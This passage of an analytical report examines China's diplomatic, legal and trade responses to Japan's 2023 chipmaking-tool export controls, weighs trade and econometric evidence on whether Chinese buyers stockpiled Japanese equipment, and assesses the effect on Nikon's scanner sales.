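# China's response to Japan's 2023 chip equipment controls: protest, import surge and domestic substitutes

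## Japan's 2023 export rules and Beijing's case against them

On 23 July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of advanced chipmaking tools, the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. The rules name no country, but the United States had restricted sales of such tools to China in October 2022 and then asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps. China was also the largest foreign buyer of Japanese chipmaking tools. The Chinese government protested when Tokyo announced the plan on 31 March 2023, and again each time Japan lengthened the list. Chinese chipmakers bought record amounts of Japanese equipment, and China's own toolmakers gained market share at home. Analysts still disagree about how far the rules caused either trend.

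### Which tools the rules cover

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film of metal, silicon or insulating material. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the resist, over the film. A lithography scanner shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, and a lens shrinks the image onto the resist. A developing tool washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film where the resist is gone. Cleaning tools take off residue between steps, annealing tools heat the wafer to repair flaws in the new material, and inspection tools look for defects. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

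Lithography largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Lines get finer with shorter wavelengths of light and with lenses that gather light from a wider angle, measured as numerical aperture. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion scanners get past that limit by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

The Japanese rule uses this relation as a test. According to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023), an exporter needs a licence for a scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more if 0.25 times the wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture, is 45 or less. The results below use typical apertures for each kind of scanner.

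| Type of lithography | Wavelength (nm) | Typical top aperture | Result of the formula | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 | 0.65 | 140 | No |
| KrF | 248 | 0.93 | 67 | No |
| Dry ArF | 193 | 0.93 | 52 | No |
| ArF immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | Yes |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | Does not apply | Not under this item |

A scanner using 193-nanometre light meets the test only if its aperture is about 1.07 or more, so in practice the rule covers immersion machines but not older dry ones. Immersion scanners print 28-nanometre chips, which the industry counts as mature, as well as much finer ones, so the rule also affects some ordinary chipmaking. Extreme ultraviolet scanners fall outside this item because of their short wavelength, but Japan had none to license because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

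The scanner is one of 23 items on the list. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, summarised the draft in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), which sorts the items into six groups: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection. Many of the deposition tools deposit a particular material, such as cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium, or fill very narrow trenches with insulator. One etching item covers tools that can cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Five items support extreme ultraviolet lithography: a protective cover for the mask, the machine that makes the cover, and tools that coat the mask, inspect it, or apply and develop the resist. The Bangkok Post's *Japan tightens exports of chip gear* (2023) named Nikon, Screen Holdings and Lasertec among the suppliers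 of the listed tools.

### How the licences work

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires exporters of listed goods to obtain a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). A cabinet order sets out broad categories, and a ministerial ordinance specifies the technical details. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that METI changed only the ordinance, raising the number of controlled categories of chipmaking tools from 10 to 33. METI issued the final text on 23 May 2023, after a month of public comment.

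An exporter normally needs an individual licence for each shipment, but a company with good internal controls can apply for a bulk licence that covers many. For the new items, METI made its simpler bulk licences available for exports to 42 destinations. According to CISTEC, the ministry started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). It then removed Russia and Japan itself and added Taiwan and Singapore. Exports to about 160 other destinations, including China, require individual licences.

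However, Nakagawa and colleagues, writing on the draft in mid-May, found that one kind of bulk licence remained possible for China, for repeated exports to the same customer. If METI agreed, a toolmaker with an established Chinese client might therefore avoid applying for a licence for each shipment.

Trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura gave the government's reason for the rules on 31 March, in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He said that advanced chips could serve military purposes and that existing controls did not cover the high-performance tools that make them. He described the measure as a control, not a ban, and said exports would go ahead as usual where METI saw no risk of military use.

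Nishimura also denied that Japan was following the American rules of October 2022, and the two lists differ. CISTEC compared the deposition tools and found that one Japanese item covered at least 95% of the corresponding American entry, while the other ten covered tools that the entry did not. Japan's list was therefore longer for deposition tools, but it was looser in other respects. American companies could not repair restricted machines already in China, and *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reported that the United States was still pressing Japan and the Netherlands to impose the same limit. The Dutch government had announced its own restrictions in March 2023 and published detailed rules that summer.

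### Beijing's case and Tokyo's answers

Beijing immediately warned against moves that "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" trade, as Hasegawa and Hiyama (2023) reported in *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment*. Two days later, on 2 April, Foreign Minister Qin Gang told his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, in Beijing that Japan "should not help a villain do evil", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qin Gang Holds Talks with Japanese Minister for Foreign Affairs Yoshimasa Hayashi* (2023). By "villain" he meant the United States. Chinese diplomats raised the matter at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 3 and 4 April. The same week, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) promised "decisive measures" if Japan persisted, as quoted in SMM's *China Responds to Japan's Plans to Impose Exports Restrictions on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*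 (2023).

China made its firmest threat while the rules were still in draft. When METI issued the final text on 23 May, MOFCOM called it an abuse of export controls and reserved the right to respond (Xinhua, *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). MOFCOM spokesperson Shu Jueting repeated the main objections on 13 July (Wang, *Ministry criticizes upcoming trade restrictions from Japan*, 2023). On 24 July, the day after the rules took effect, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had protested to Japan at various levels and would "closely follow the impact of the restrictions".

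These statements make four claims: the rules target China, breach international trade rules, hurt Japanese companies, and will drive China to make its own tools.

Mao said on 24 July that the restrictions "explicitly target China", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2023* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Read literally, that is wrong. Nishimura said that Japan had no particular country in mind, and Hayashi told reporters in Beijing that the rules were "not aimed at a specific country", as Hong Kong Free Press reported. *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a translation of the final texts by the American think tank CSIS, also stresses that they apply regardless of destination.

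Beijing's complaint has more merit than its wording suggests, because Japan's rules, though neutrally written, were probably aimed mainly at China. Taiwan and Singapore, two chipmaking centres outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, got the simpler licences, so China was by far the largest buyer still facing individual review. A reporter questioning Nishimura said China took around 30% of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools. The headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, describes the rules as made with exports to China in mind, and the article reports that Japan was falling into step with the United States.

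Feng (2023), in *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export Restrictions Deal*, gives the fullest account of the exchange at the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods. China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to confirm whether they had a joint agreement on chip exports. If they had, it argued, they had to notify the other members so that the WTO could review it, and failing to do so broke the principle of transparency. Japan replied that it was applying its own foreign trade law, in line with WTO rules, to protect international peace and security. The United States said that the council was not the place to discuss national security. The European Union, speaking for the Netherlands, said that EU law lets member states add their own export controls on security grounds.

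According to Feng, nobody answered the question about the agreement. The question was fair, since Bloomberg had reported in January that the three governments had a deal and none of them had published one. The broader charge is harder to settle, because the WTO's treaty on goods generally forbids export restrictions, including licences, but exempts certain measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security. Japan's stated reason appeals to that exemption. China chose a mild procedure by raising a "trade concern", which leads to discussion but never to a ruling. It was one of 41 that the council heard at that meeting, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *US and China Clash Over National Security Exception at Goods Council Meeting*.

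China argued that the controls would harm Japanese companies. Mao said on 3 April that Japan's chip industry exported more than $10 billion a year to China, and that China took a quarter of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools (Zhou, 2023). MOFCOM added in May that some Japanese industry groups and companies had raised concerns during the public comment period. Nishimura replied that METI had spoken to the companies and understood the overall effect on them to be limited. The two positions are compatible, because Mao's quarter covers every kind of chipmaking tool, including older kinds that need no licence. Neither government published an estimate for the 23 controlled items alone.

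Qin had also appealed to Japanese memory, telling Hayashi that the United States had once "brutally contained" Japan's chip industry and was now doing the same to China. He was referring to the trade conflict of the 1980s, which ended in an agreement between Washington and Tokyo that many Japanese blame for the industry's decline. A reporter had raised the same history with Nishimura on 14 February, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Nishimura mostly blamed Japanese choices for the fall in market share from 50% to about 10%, saying that companies had kept development in-house and scattered their engineers. But he conceded that American hostility to Japan's industrial policy had kept the government from backing large investments. Qin was therefore partly right about the history, but Nishimura drew the opposite lesson from it, that Japan should now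 develop advanced chips with the United States and Europe.

"The blockade will only further stimulate China's determination for independence and self-development," Qin said. Neither Nishimura nor Hayashi responded to this claim in their public remarks. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at the Japanese brokerage Toyo Securities, partly agreed with it. He told the Bangkok Post that China would have to develop its own machines over the long term, but that a complete split in technical standards would make it hard for China to produce chips cheaply. Qin's claim is the main support for the warning about Japanese companies, because customers who learn to build their own tools may never come back and may start to compete. It is also a slightly odd point to make in a protest, since self-reliance in chips was already Beijing's aim and Qin was telling Hayashi that Japan would advance it.

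### Later additions and a private threat

In April 2024, Japan announced plans for further controls on semiconductor-related items. MOFCOM expressed "serious concerns", TechNode reported, and repeated its argument that an overstretched idea of national security was disrupting supply chains.

Leonard and colleagues reported in September 2024 that senior Chinese officials had used harsher language in private, repeatedly threatening severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Their sources were unnamed people familiar with the talks. Toyota had told officials in Tokyo that it feared China might respond by cutting off the critical minerals that carmakers need. The company's concerns carried weight, partly because it had invested in the chip plant that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was building in Kumamoto. China had also temporarily stopped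 exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, after a clash in disputed waters.

Washington was pressing Tokyo in the opposite direction. American officials were working with Tokyo to secure mineral supplies, and they kept in reserve the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with even small amounts of American technology. China's Foreign Ministry said publicly only that it opposed attempts to lure other countries into a technology blockade. The evidence for China's reported threat therefore comes from anonymous accounts, though Leonard and colleagues had more than one source and Toyota did not deny the story when they asked.

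Japan went ahead anyway, publishing a draft in January 2025 that added advanced chips, lithography equipment and the cryocoolers that quantum computers need. Negishi (2025) reported in *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* that officials proposed the controls because such chips could improve precision-guided weapons and quantum computers could break encryption. The draft also tightened restrictions on testing and measurement equipment, design software and materials, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). On 3 April METI confirmed additions that included some chip-testing equipment, photomasks, annealing machines and tools that lower the error rate of lithography machines. Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) reported that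 they would take effect on 28 May.

MOFCOM protested on 31 January and again on 3 April, using almost the same sentence both times. In the April version, published in Xinhua's *China voices opposition to Japan's semiconductor export controls* (2025), the ministry said "certain countries" had "generalized the concept of national security" to suppress China's chip industry. In both statements it kept open the option of "necessary measures" but named none.

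### What China did

China restricted trade in these years, first in two metals and later with Japan in particular. It did not mention Japan's chip rules in its official explanations.

On 3 July 2023, after Japan had issued its rules but before they took effect, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, metals used in semiconductors and other high-technology goods, would need licences from 1 August. A Chinese spokeswoman called the country's export controls "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" and stressed that they applied to all destinations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *China Imposes New Export Controls on Two Minerals Critical to the Manufacture of Semiconductors* (2023) doubted that this fully explained the measure. It noted that the announcement followed several countries' restrictions on exports to China, and singled out the American rules and the Dutch rules of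 a few days before, but did not mention Japan's. The licences may plausibly have been a general response to foreign chip controls, but there is no direct evidence that China meant them as a reply to Japan. China's controls took the same legal form as Japan's, a licence requirement that covers all destinations and names no country, and outsiders had the same grounds for doubting that they were neutral.

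The 2026 measures name Japan and arose from a different dispute. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, the self-ruled island that Beijing claims. The two countries also had older disputes. When Qin and Hayashi met in 2023, they also argued over the release of water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, China's detention of a Japanese businessman on suspicion of espionage, and the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyus.

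On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone else whose work could strengthen Japan's military. MOFCOM (2026) gave Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan as the reason. Later that month, Beijing Review reported that a ministry spokesperson had attributed China's measures toward Japan in general to Takaichi's "erroneous remarks and actions". The spokesperson also defended export control as a widely accepted international practice that serves world peace and non-proliferation, much as Japan had defended its chip rules at the WTO.

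MOFCOM then began to name organisations. On 24 February it barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese entities, including a Mitsubishi shipbuilding company, and put 20 more, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list. MOFCOM (2026) said the purpose was to curb Japan's "remilitarization". On 29 June it extended the ban to another 20 entities, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, and added 20 more to the watch list. MOFCOM (2026) accused Japan of speeding up its military build-up since February. To supply an entity on the watch list, exporters must file a risk assessment and a written pledge that the goods will not be used for military purposes, and the ministry's review has no time limit.

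Dichlorosilane, which chipmakers use to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials, comes closest to the chip trade. MOFCOM opened an investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane on 7 January 2026, the day after the dual-use ban, in response to a complaint of dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). Chinese producers had submitted evidence that the price of the Japanese product fell by 31% between 2022 and 2024 while imports grew, CGTN (2026) reported. On 7 September the ministry found provisionally that Japanese companies had dumped the chemical by margins of 80.8% to 99.2% and had injured Chinese producers, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026). From the next day, importers had to pay cash deposits at the rate set for each supplier.

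Tokyo protested, and Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara promised to "respond appropriately". Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*, count the investigation among China's measures against Japan and place it in the context of the dispute over Taiwan. The timing supports them, because the investigation opened one day after a ban that China openly tied to Taiwan, and two and a half years after the chip rules took effect. The deposits also cost China money, since Chinese importers pay them and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chip factories need.

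## How much Chinese buying of Japanese tools rose, and whether it was stockpiling

Japan's exports of chipmaking tools to China nearly doubled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, although the 2023 controls took effect in between. The three competing explanations are a rush to buy before the rules took effect, ordinary factory expansion, and buying in case the rules were widened later.

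If Chinese chipmakers rushed to import the listed tools before 23 July 2023, imports should have jumped after the announcement on 31 March and dropped sharply after 23 July.

Chinese companies were building factories for mature chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. If this expansion, rather than stockpiling, drove the buying, purchases would follow construction schedules instead of policy dates. They would be mainly older tools that need no licence, come from every supplier country, and taper off as the factories filled up.

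Under the insurance explanation, chipmakers bought unrestricted tools early in case Japan or the United States restricted them next. Buying would then continue well after July 2023, especially of tools that seemed likely to be restricted, and would fall only when buyers had enough or stopped worrying. Both a rush and insurance buying count as stockpiling, which means buying earlier or more than production needs for fear of being cut off.

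Delivery times make a large rush unlikely. Toolmakers usually deliver six to twelve months after an order, but only 16 weeks separated the announcement from the start of the controls on 23 July. A chipmaker that ordered a listed tool in April 2023 would normally have received it after that date, when the exporter needed a licence. To get tools sooner, it had to speed up orders it had already placed. The lag also makes it hard to tell from trade figures when tools were ordered. Most tools that arrived in the summer of 2023 were ordered between mid-2022 and early 2023, around the time of the American controls of October 2022.

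### What Japanese customs recorded

In June 2023, the last full month before the controls, shipments of Japanese tools to China rose 41.6% from May but were still 10.5% lower than a year earlier. This is at best weak evidence of a rush to buy before the controls. The large year-on-year increases came later, at about 40% in the third quarter of 2023 and 82% in the first quarter of 2024, when China took more than half of Japan's tool exports for the third straight quarter.

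Three releases from Japan's Ministry of Finance extend the series: *Value of Exports and Imports 2024 (Calendar Year) (January-June) (Provisional)* (2024), *Value of Exports and Imports 2024 (Fiscal Year) (April-September) (Fixed Annual)* (2025) and *Value of Exports and Imports July 2026* (2026). The table converts their totals to monthly averages. The rows for 2023 and July 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in the later releases. The half-year periods overlap.

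| Period | Exports to China, ¥ billion a month | Tonnes a month | China's share of Japan's tool exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 99 | 4,070 | 34% |
| April–September 2023 | 121 | 4,840 | 44% |
| January–June 2024 | 182 | 6,120 | 51% |
| April–September 2024 | 185 | 6,150 | 50% |
| July 2025 | 156 | 5,640 | 45% |
| July 2026 | 207 | 8,270 | 42% |

The ministry's category, "semicon machinery etc", probably includes some related machinery and parts, so it overstates trade in chipmaking tools alone. The weak yen may also have inflated the export values, so weight is a useful check. In the first half of 2024, the value of exports to China rose 83.5% from a year earlier and their weight rose 50.2%, so Chinese buyers were taking much more equipment as well as paying more yen per tonne.

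Growth slowed to 52.4% in April–September 2024, mainly because it was measured against a period when exports had already climbed. The monthly average barely changed. By July 2025 the value was 14% below the early 2024 average, which could have been the start of the drop expected after stockpiling. In July 2026, however, exports to China were 32.6% higher than a year earlier and above the 2024 plateau in both value and weight. A few expensive machines can distort a single month's total, but three years after the controls began there was no sign of a collapse.

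Japan's tool exports to countries other than China fell by about 7% in the first half of 2024, which may have left Japanese toolmakers free to fill Chinese orders sooner. In July 2026, by contrast, exports to the rest of the world rose by about 47%, faster than exports to China, and those to South Korea rose 76.9%. The latest rise in Chinese buying therefore looks like part of a worldwide increase in demand for tools.

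China's imports from all countries rose much more steeply in late 2023, but Dutch scanners inflated the totals because the Netherlands let ASML keep shipping some restricted machines until the end of that year. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how Chinese buyers responded to Japan's controls.

### A statistical test of the 2023 surge

Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi (2025), in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, tested whether the surge was unusual after accounting for other trends. They used monthly trade data from January 2021 to December 2023 to estimate two equations, one for Japan's exports and one for China's imports.

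The export equation covers Japanese shipments to 151 countries. The economists divided the countries into three groups: China with Hong Kong; the other destinations that now needed individual licences; and the 42 destinations for which Japan kept simpler bulk licences, which served as the comparison group. They also compared chipmaking tools with 27 other kinds of machinery that the controls did not affect, such as machines that make blank wafers. In simplified notation, the equation is:

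Exports = exp(β₁·ROW·Treat·Announce + β₂·ROW·Treat·Enforce + γ₁·CN·Treat·Announce + γ₂·CN·Treat·Enforce + ρ·CN·Treat·US + fixed effects) × error

Each variable equals 1 or 0. *Treat* is 1 for chipmaking tools, *CN* for China and *ROW* for the other individual-licence countries. *Announce* is 1 from April to July 2023, and *Enforce* from August 2023. *US* is 1 once the American controls of October 2022 are in force. The fixed effects remove a country's lasting preference for a product, worldwide swings in trade in that product, and a country's monthly swings in demand for machinery in general. The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ measure how far exports of chipmaking tools to China departed from the level expected from the comparison countries and products.

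A coefficient *c* in this kind of equation means a change of exp(*c*) − 1, so the estimate of 0.191 for the announcement period is an increase of about 21%, and the estimate of 0.562 for the months after enforcement is an increase of about 75%. The first estimate is only weakly significant, but the second is strongly significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 141%. Both stayed positive and significant when the economists allowed for seasonal patterns and for separate long-run trends in each country and product.

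Exports rose gradually after the announcement and rose further once licences were compulsory. This is evidence against a rush to buy before the controls took effect, which would have produced a peak before 23 July and a fall after it. However, the data end five months after enforcement, too early to show whether exports dropped later.

The study's summary says that the restriction "significantly increased" exports to China, but the method can show only when exports rose, not why. Part of the 75% also comes from a decline in exports to the comparison countries, mainly Taiwan, after March 2023. Exports to the other individual-licence countries rose too, by about 65% relative to the comparison group after enforcement, and Malaysia seems to account for much of that. Malaysian factories had far less reason than Chinese ones to fear being cut off, so fear of losing supply cannot be the only explanation.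 The Malaysian comparison is unreliable, though, because exports to that group of countries were already moving differently before the announcement and the result weakened in one of the checks.

Chinese buying may also have picked up before Japan announced anything. The coefficient for the American controls was 0.262, equivalent to a rise of about 30% in Japanese tool exports to China from October 2022. This estimate was only weakly significant, and in the two checks it was about the same size but not significant. Hayakawa and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by Hayakawa alone, which found that American and Dutch tool exports to China fell after the American controls while Japan's did not. Some Chinese chipmakers may have turned to Japan because American suppliers were no longer available or reliable.

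Japan records exports of all tools for making chip circuits under a single trade code, so the data don't separate restricted machines from unrestricted ones. A large rise in sales of unrestricted tools could therefore hide a smaller fall in sales of restricted ones.

Exports to China of inspection equipment, which has its own code, rose by about 110% after enforcement, relative to the comparison group. But the only inspection tool on the 2023 list checks masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and China cannot buy the scanners that use those masks, so the growth almost certainly came from inspection tools that needed no individual licence.

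### Which tools Chinese companies bought

The export equation cannot separate stockpiling from a boom in Chinese demand for chipmaking tools. Its fixed effects control for China's general demand for machinery and the world's demand for chipmaking tools, but not for a rise in China's demand for chipmaking tools in particular. A wave of building chip factories in China would raise the China coefficient just as fear of new controls would.

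The import equation partly answers this objection. It uses Chinese customs data, which divide chipmaking tools into ten types, and compares imports from Japan with those from other countries:

Imports = exp(JP·Announce·Treat′·β₁ + JP·Enforce·Treat′·β₂ + controls + fixed effects) × error

*JP* is 1 for imports from Japan, and *Treat′* is a set of ten 0/1 variables, one for each type of tool, so β₁ and β₂ each contain ten coefficients. The control variables account for the American rules of October 2022 and the Dutch rules of 2023. The sample covers 97 supplier countries. The fixed effects now remove China's total demand for each type of tool in each month, so if Chinese factories bought twice as many etching tools from every country, the Japanese coefficient for etching would not change.

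The table gives the economists' main estimates for the five types that showed a consistent change in all three versions of the equation. The other five types, including etching and heat treatment tools, showed no consistent change.

| Type of tool | China's imports from Japan in 2022, $ million | April–July 2023 | August–December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-and-repeat aligners | 390 | No consistent change | +411% |
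| Other projection lithography | 902 | +143% | No consistent change |
| Physical vapour deposition | 77 | No consistent change | −65% |
| Ion implanters | 167 | −66% | No consistent change |
| Other machines | 1,234 | No consistent change | +73% |

Japanese exports rose broadly, but Japan's position relative to other suppliers improved in some types of tool, worsened in others and held steady in half of them. Much of the total increase therefore probably reflected a general rise in Chinese demand rather than a reaction to Japan in particular.

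The largest gain was in step-and-repeat aligners, lithography machines that expose one small area of the wafer at a time. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were unrestricted i-line or KrF machines, which Chinese factories may use to make power chips for electric vehicles. That fits factory expansion well, but it would also fit stockpiling if buyers expected Japan to restrict older lithography next.

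The best evidence of a rush is in the category "other projection lithography", where imports from Japan more than doubled between the announcement and enforcement of the controls, then returned to about their usual level. The category probably includes immersion scanners, because China's imports of the same type from the Netherlands rose to about six times their expected level while ASML was still allowed to ship. Some Chinese buyers may well have persuaded Japanese suppliers to deliver scanners early. But if buyers had only moved purchases forward, imports should have fallen below normal afterwards, and they did not clearly do so.

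By contrast, imports of deposition tools from Japan showed no consistent rise before the deadline, although these tools make up 11 of the 23 listed items. They accounted for only about 8% of the tools that China imported from Japan in 2022, which helps explain why such a long list did not reduce total imports. Imports of physical vapour deposition equipment, which coats wafers with vaporised material, later fell. This is the clearest sign that the licences may have reduced trade, though a switch to other suppliers could also have caused the fall.

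The import equation also has weaknesses. Its benchmark for the 411% rise in lithography is a handful of very small suppliers, because it treats Dutch sales as a special case from April 2023. China bought $2.5 billion of lithography tools from the Netherlands in 2022 but only $17 million from the United States. The equation also controls for a general boom in tool buying, but not for one that favours Japanese products within a single trade code, such as a boom in the mature chips for which Japanese tools are best suited. If Chinese factories suddenly wanted many simple i-line machines, and Japan was the main country selling them, the result would look like a special preference for Japan.

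### The gaps between national rules

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has made the broadest case that China was stockpiling. In 2025 it published sales data from five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and accounted for 39% of the companies' combined revenue.

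These figures are a better measure of the whole market than of Japanese suppliers, because Tokyo Electron is the only Japanese company among the five and ASML's scanners account for much of the total. They also include maintenance, and most cover company fiscal years, which end at different times.

The committee argued that gaps between national rules made the purchases possible. American companies need a licence for most sales to Chinese chipmakers on the US Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Washington considers a security risk. Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of certain advanced tools to all of China, but have few comparable limits on sales to specific companies. The United States also exempted both countries from its rule on foreign-made tools. Many tools can make either advanced or mature chips, and most Chinese companies could buy those freely from any of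 the three countries.

The committee's sales data support this argument. Between 2022 and 2024, Tokyo Electron and ASML more than tripled their combined revenue from Chinese companies on a US restricted list at the time of sale. The three American toolmakers' sales to such companies fell 56%.

Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025), in *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior*, found a different pattern among Japanese exporters generally. Using customs records, they found that Japanese firms sold significantly less to Chinese companies after Washington added them to the Entity List, for listings made by the end of 2022. The affected exporters sold more to unlisted Chinese companies. The two findings cover different exporters, lists and periods, so both may be right. Either way, American restrictions on particular buyers did not stop Japanese exporters from selling more to China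 as a whole.

The gaps explain how Chinese companies could buy so much, and why the sellers were often Japanese or Dutch, but not why the companies wanted the tools. The committee wrote of "vast stockpiles", but its evidence shows sales, not machines in storage. It was also arguing for much wider controls, including a ban on selling China any tool that can process the largest standard wafers. Parts of its account suggest that the companies were expanding production. It said that the purchases gave Chinese factories their present production capacity and helped China gain market share in mature chips, both of which required machines in use.

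Its most suggestive example of stockpiling concerns ASML. After the Dutch government restricted the company's newer immersion scanners in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of those models fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese customers could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Buyers had good reason to expect that this model would be restricted next. But it was also the best scanner they could still get, so a factory expanding its production of mature chips would have ordered it too.

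### Tools bought but left unused

No public source counts the Japanese tools that Chinese companies bought but did not install. Customs officers record when a machine is shipped, but not when a factory installs it or how many wafers it processes. To find idle tools, researchers would need either installation records or figures that match deliveries with working capacity at each factory. The toolmakers probably have the installation records, because their engineers usually set up the machines.

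If Chinese chipmakers had built up one large reserve in 2023 and 2024 and drawn on it since, imports from Japan should have fallen steeply by now. Trade data show that they instead dipped in 2025 and had passed their earlier level by July 2026. The committee's partial figures for early 2025 also show a dip in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies, after Washington had added several of their large customers to its lists.

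Continued buying does not rule out stockpiling, because Japan proposed or added controls in 2024 and 2025, which gave Chinese companies new reasons to buy early. Stockpiled tools also need not sit idle. A chipmaker that feared a ban might build a factory two years sooner than demand justified and run every tool from the first day. It would still be buying ahead of need, but the customs records would look the same as for any other new factory.

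## What the rules did to Nikon and other Japanese toolmakers

Beijing warned in 2023 that the controls would hurt Japanese companies, while trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura expected the overall effect to be limited. For almost two years after the rules took effect, sales figures supported Nishimura's forecast. The combined China sales of five leading Japanese toolmakers did not fall until the financial year that ended in March 2026. Nikon, which is not among the five, did much worse, but most of the chip business it lost seems to have been outside China.

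### Nikon's scanner sales

Nikon makes lithography scanners for chips and, separately, for display panels. When Japan announced the rules in March 2023, the company said they would probably affect two of its lithography machines and that the effect on earnings was unclear. The two were presumably immersion models, because the rules' wavelength test does not cover older types of scanner. By November 2023 Nikon was planning to sell these older types to Chinese customers. In 2024 it expressed concern about Chinese competitors.

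Nikon's profits had dropped before licences became compulsory. Net income fell 78% in the quarter that ended in June 2023, according to The Star's *Nikon dives most on record as global chip outlook darkens* (2023), because customers were making less use of their Nikon scanners for mature chips. The share price fell as much as 21% in one day. The controls began three weeks after the quarter ended, so they cannot have caused much of this directly.

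The table shows the unit sales, including refurbished machines, that Nikon reported in May 2026. The last column gives revenue in China for Nikon's Precision Equipment Business, which covers both chip and display lithography. The figures come from Nikon's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) and the results it published a year earlier.

| Year to March | ArF immersion | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line and similar | All chip scanners | Display scanners | China revenue, ¥ billion |
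|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 45 | 29 | – |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 | 46 | 16 | 46.6 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 28 | 38 | 87.9 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 81.6 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 29 | 27 | – |

Nikon's sales of immersion scanners, the only type that the rules restrict, peaked at 11 in the year the controls began and fell to three in the year to March 2025. Most of the lost sales were probably to customers outside China, which suggests that the controls were not the main cause. Nikon does not give destinations for each type of scanner, but in the year to March 2025 the business's revenue from customers in Japan fell from ¥50.8 billion to ¥15.2 billion and its European revenue fell from ¥58.4 billion to ¥21.2 billion, while its Chinese revenue nearly doubled.

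Display makers probably accounted for most of Nikon's growth in China, so the growth does not show that its chip business there was thriving. Sales of display scanners, which the 2023 controls do not cover, more than doubled that year, and Nikon reported more revenue from display lithography and less from chip lithography.

Nikon planned to sell older scanners in China, but its total sales of these i-line and KrF machines fell from 33 in the year to March 2023 to 27 the next year and 20 the year after. Yet Hayakawa and colleagues found that China's imports of step-and-repeat aligners from Japan, which were probably i-line or KrF machines, rose steeply in late 2023. Nikon may have diverted some machines to China from other markets, but Canon, Japan's other scanner maker, probably supplied most of the increase.

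Nikon's quarterly figures also show no obvious rush before the 23 July deadline. The company sold four chip scanners worldwide in April–June 2023 and 42 in the following nine months. But its sales usually peak in January–March. It also appears to count a sale only after installing the machine, so it may have shipped some of the 42 before the deadline.

Nikon could still have lost sales because of the rules. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion scanner that most Chinese customers could still buy, rose sharply in 2024, when Nikon was selling very few immersion scanners.

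Nikon was a minor supplier of immersion scanners before the controls, selling only four worldwide in the year to March 2023. It probably lost a handful of sales in China because of the rules, though even that would matter to a business that sells so few.

### The American customer

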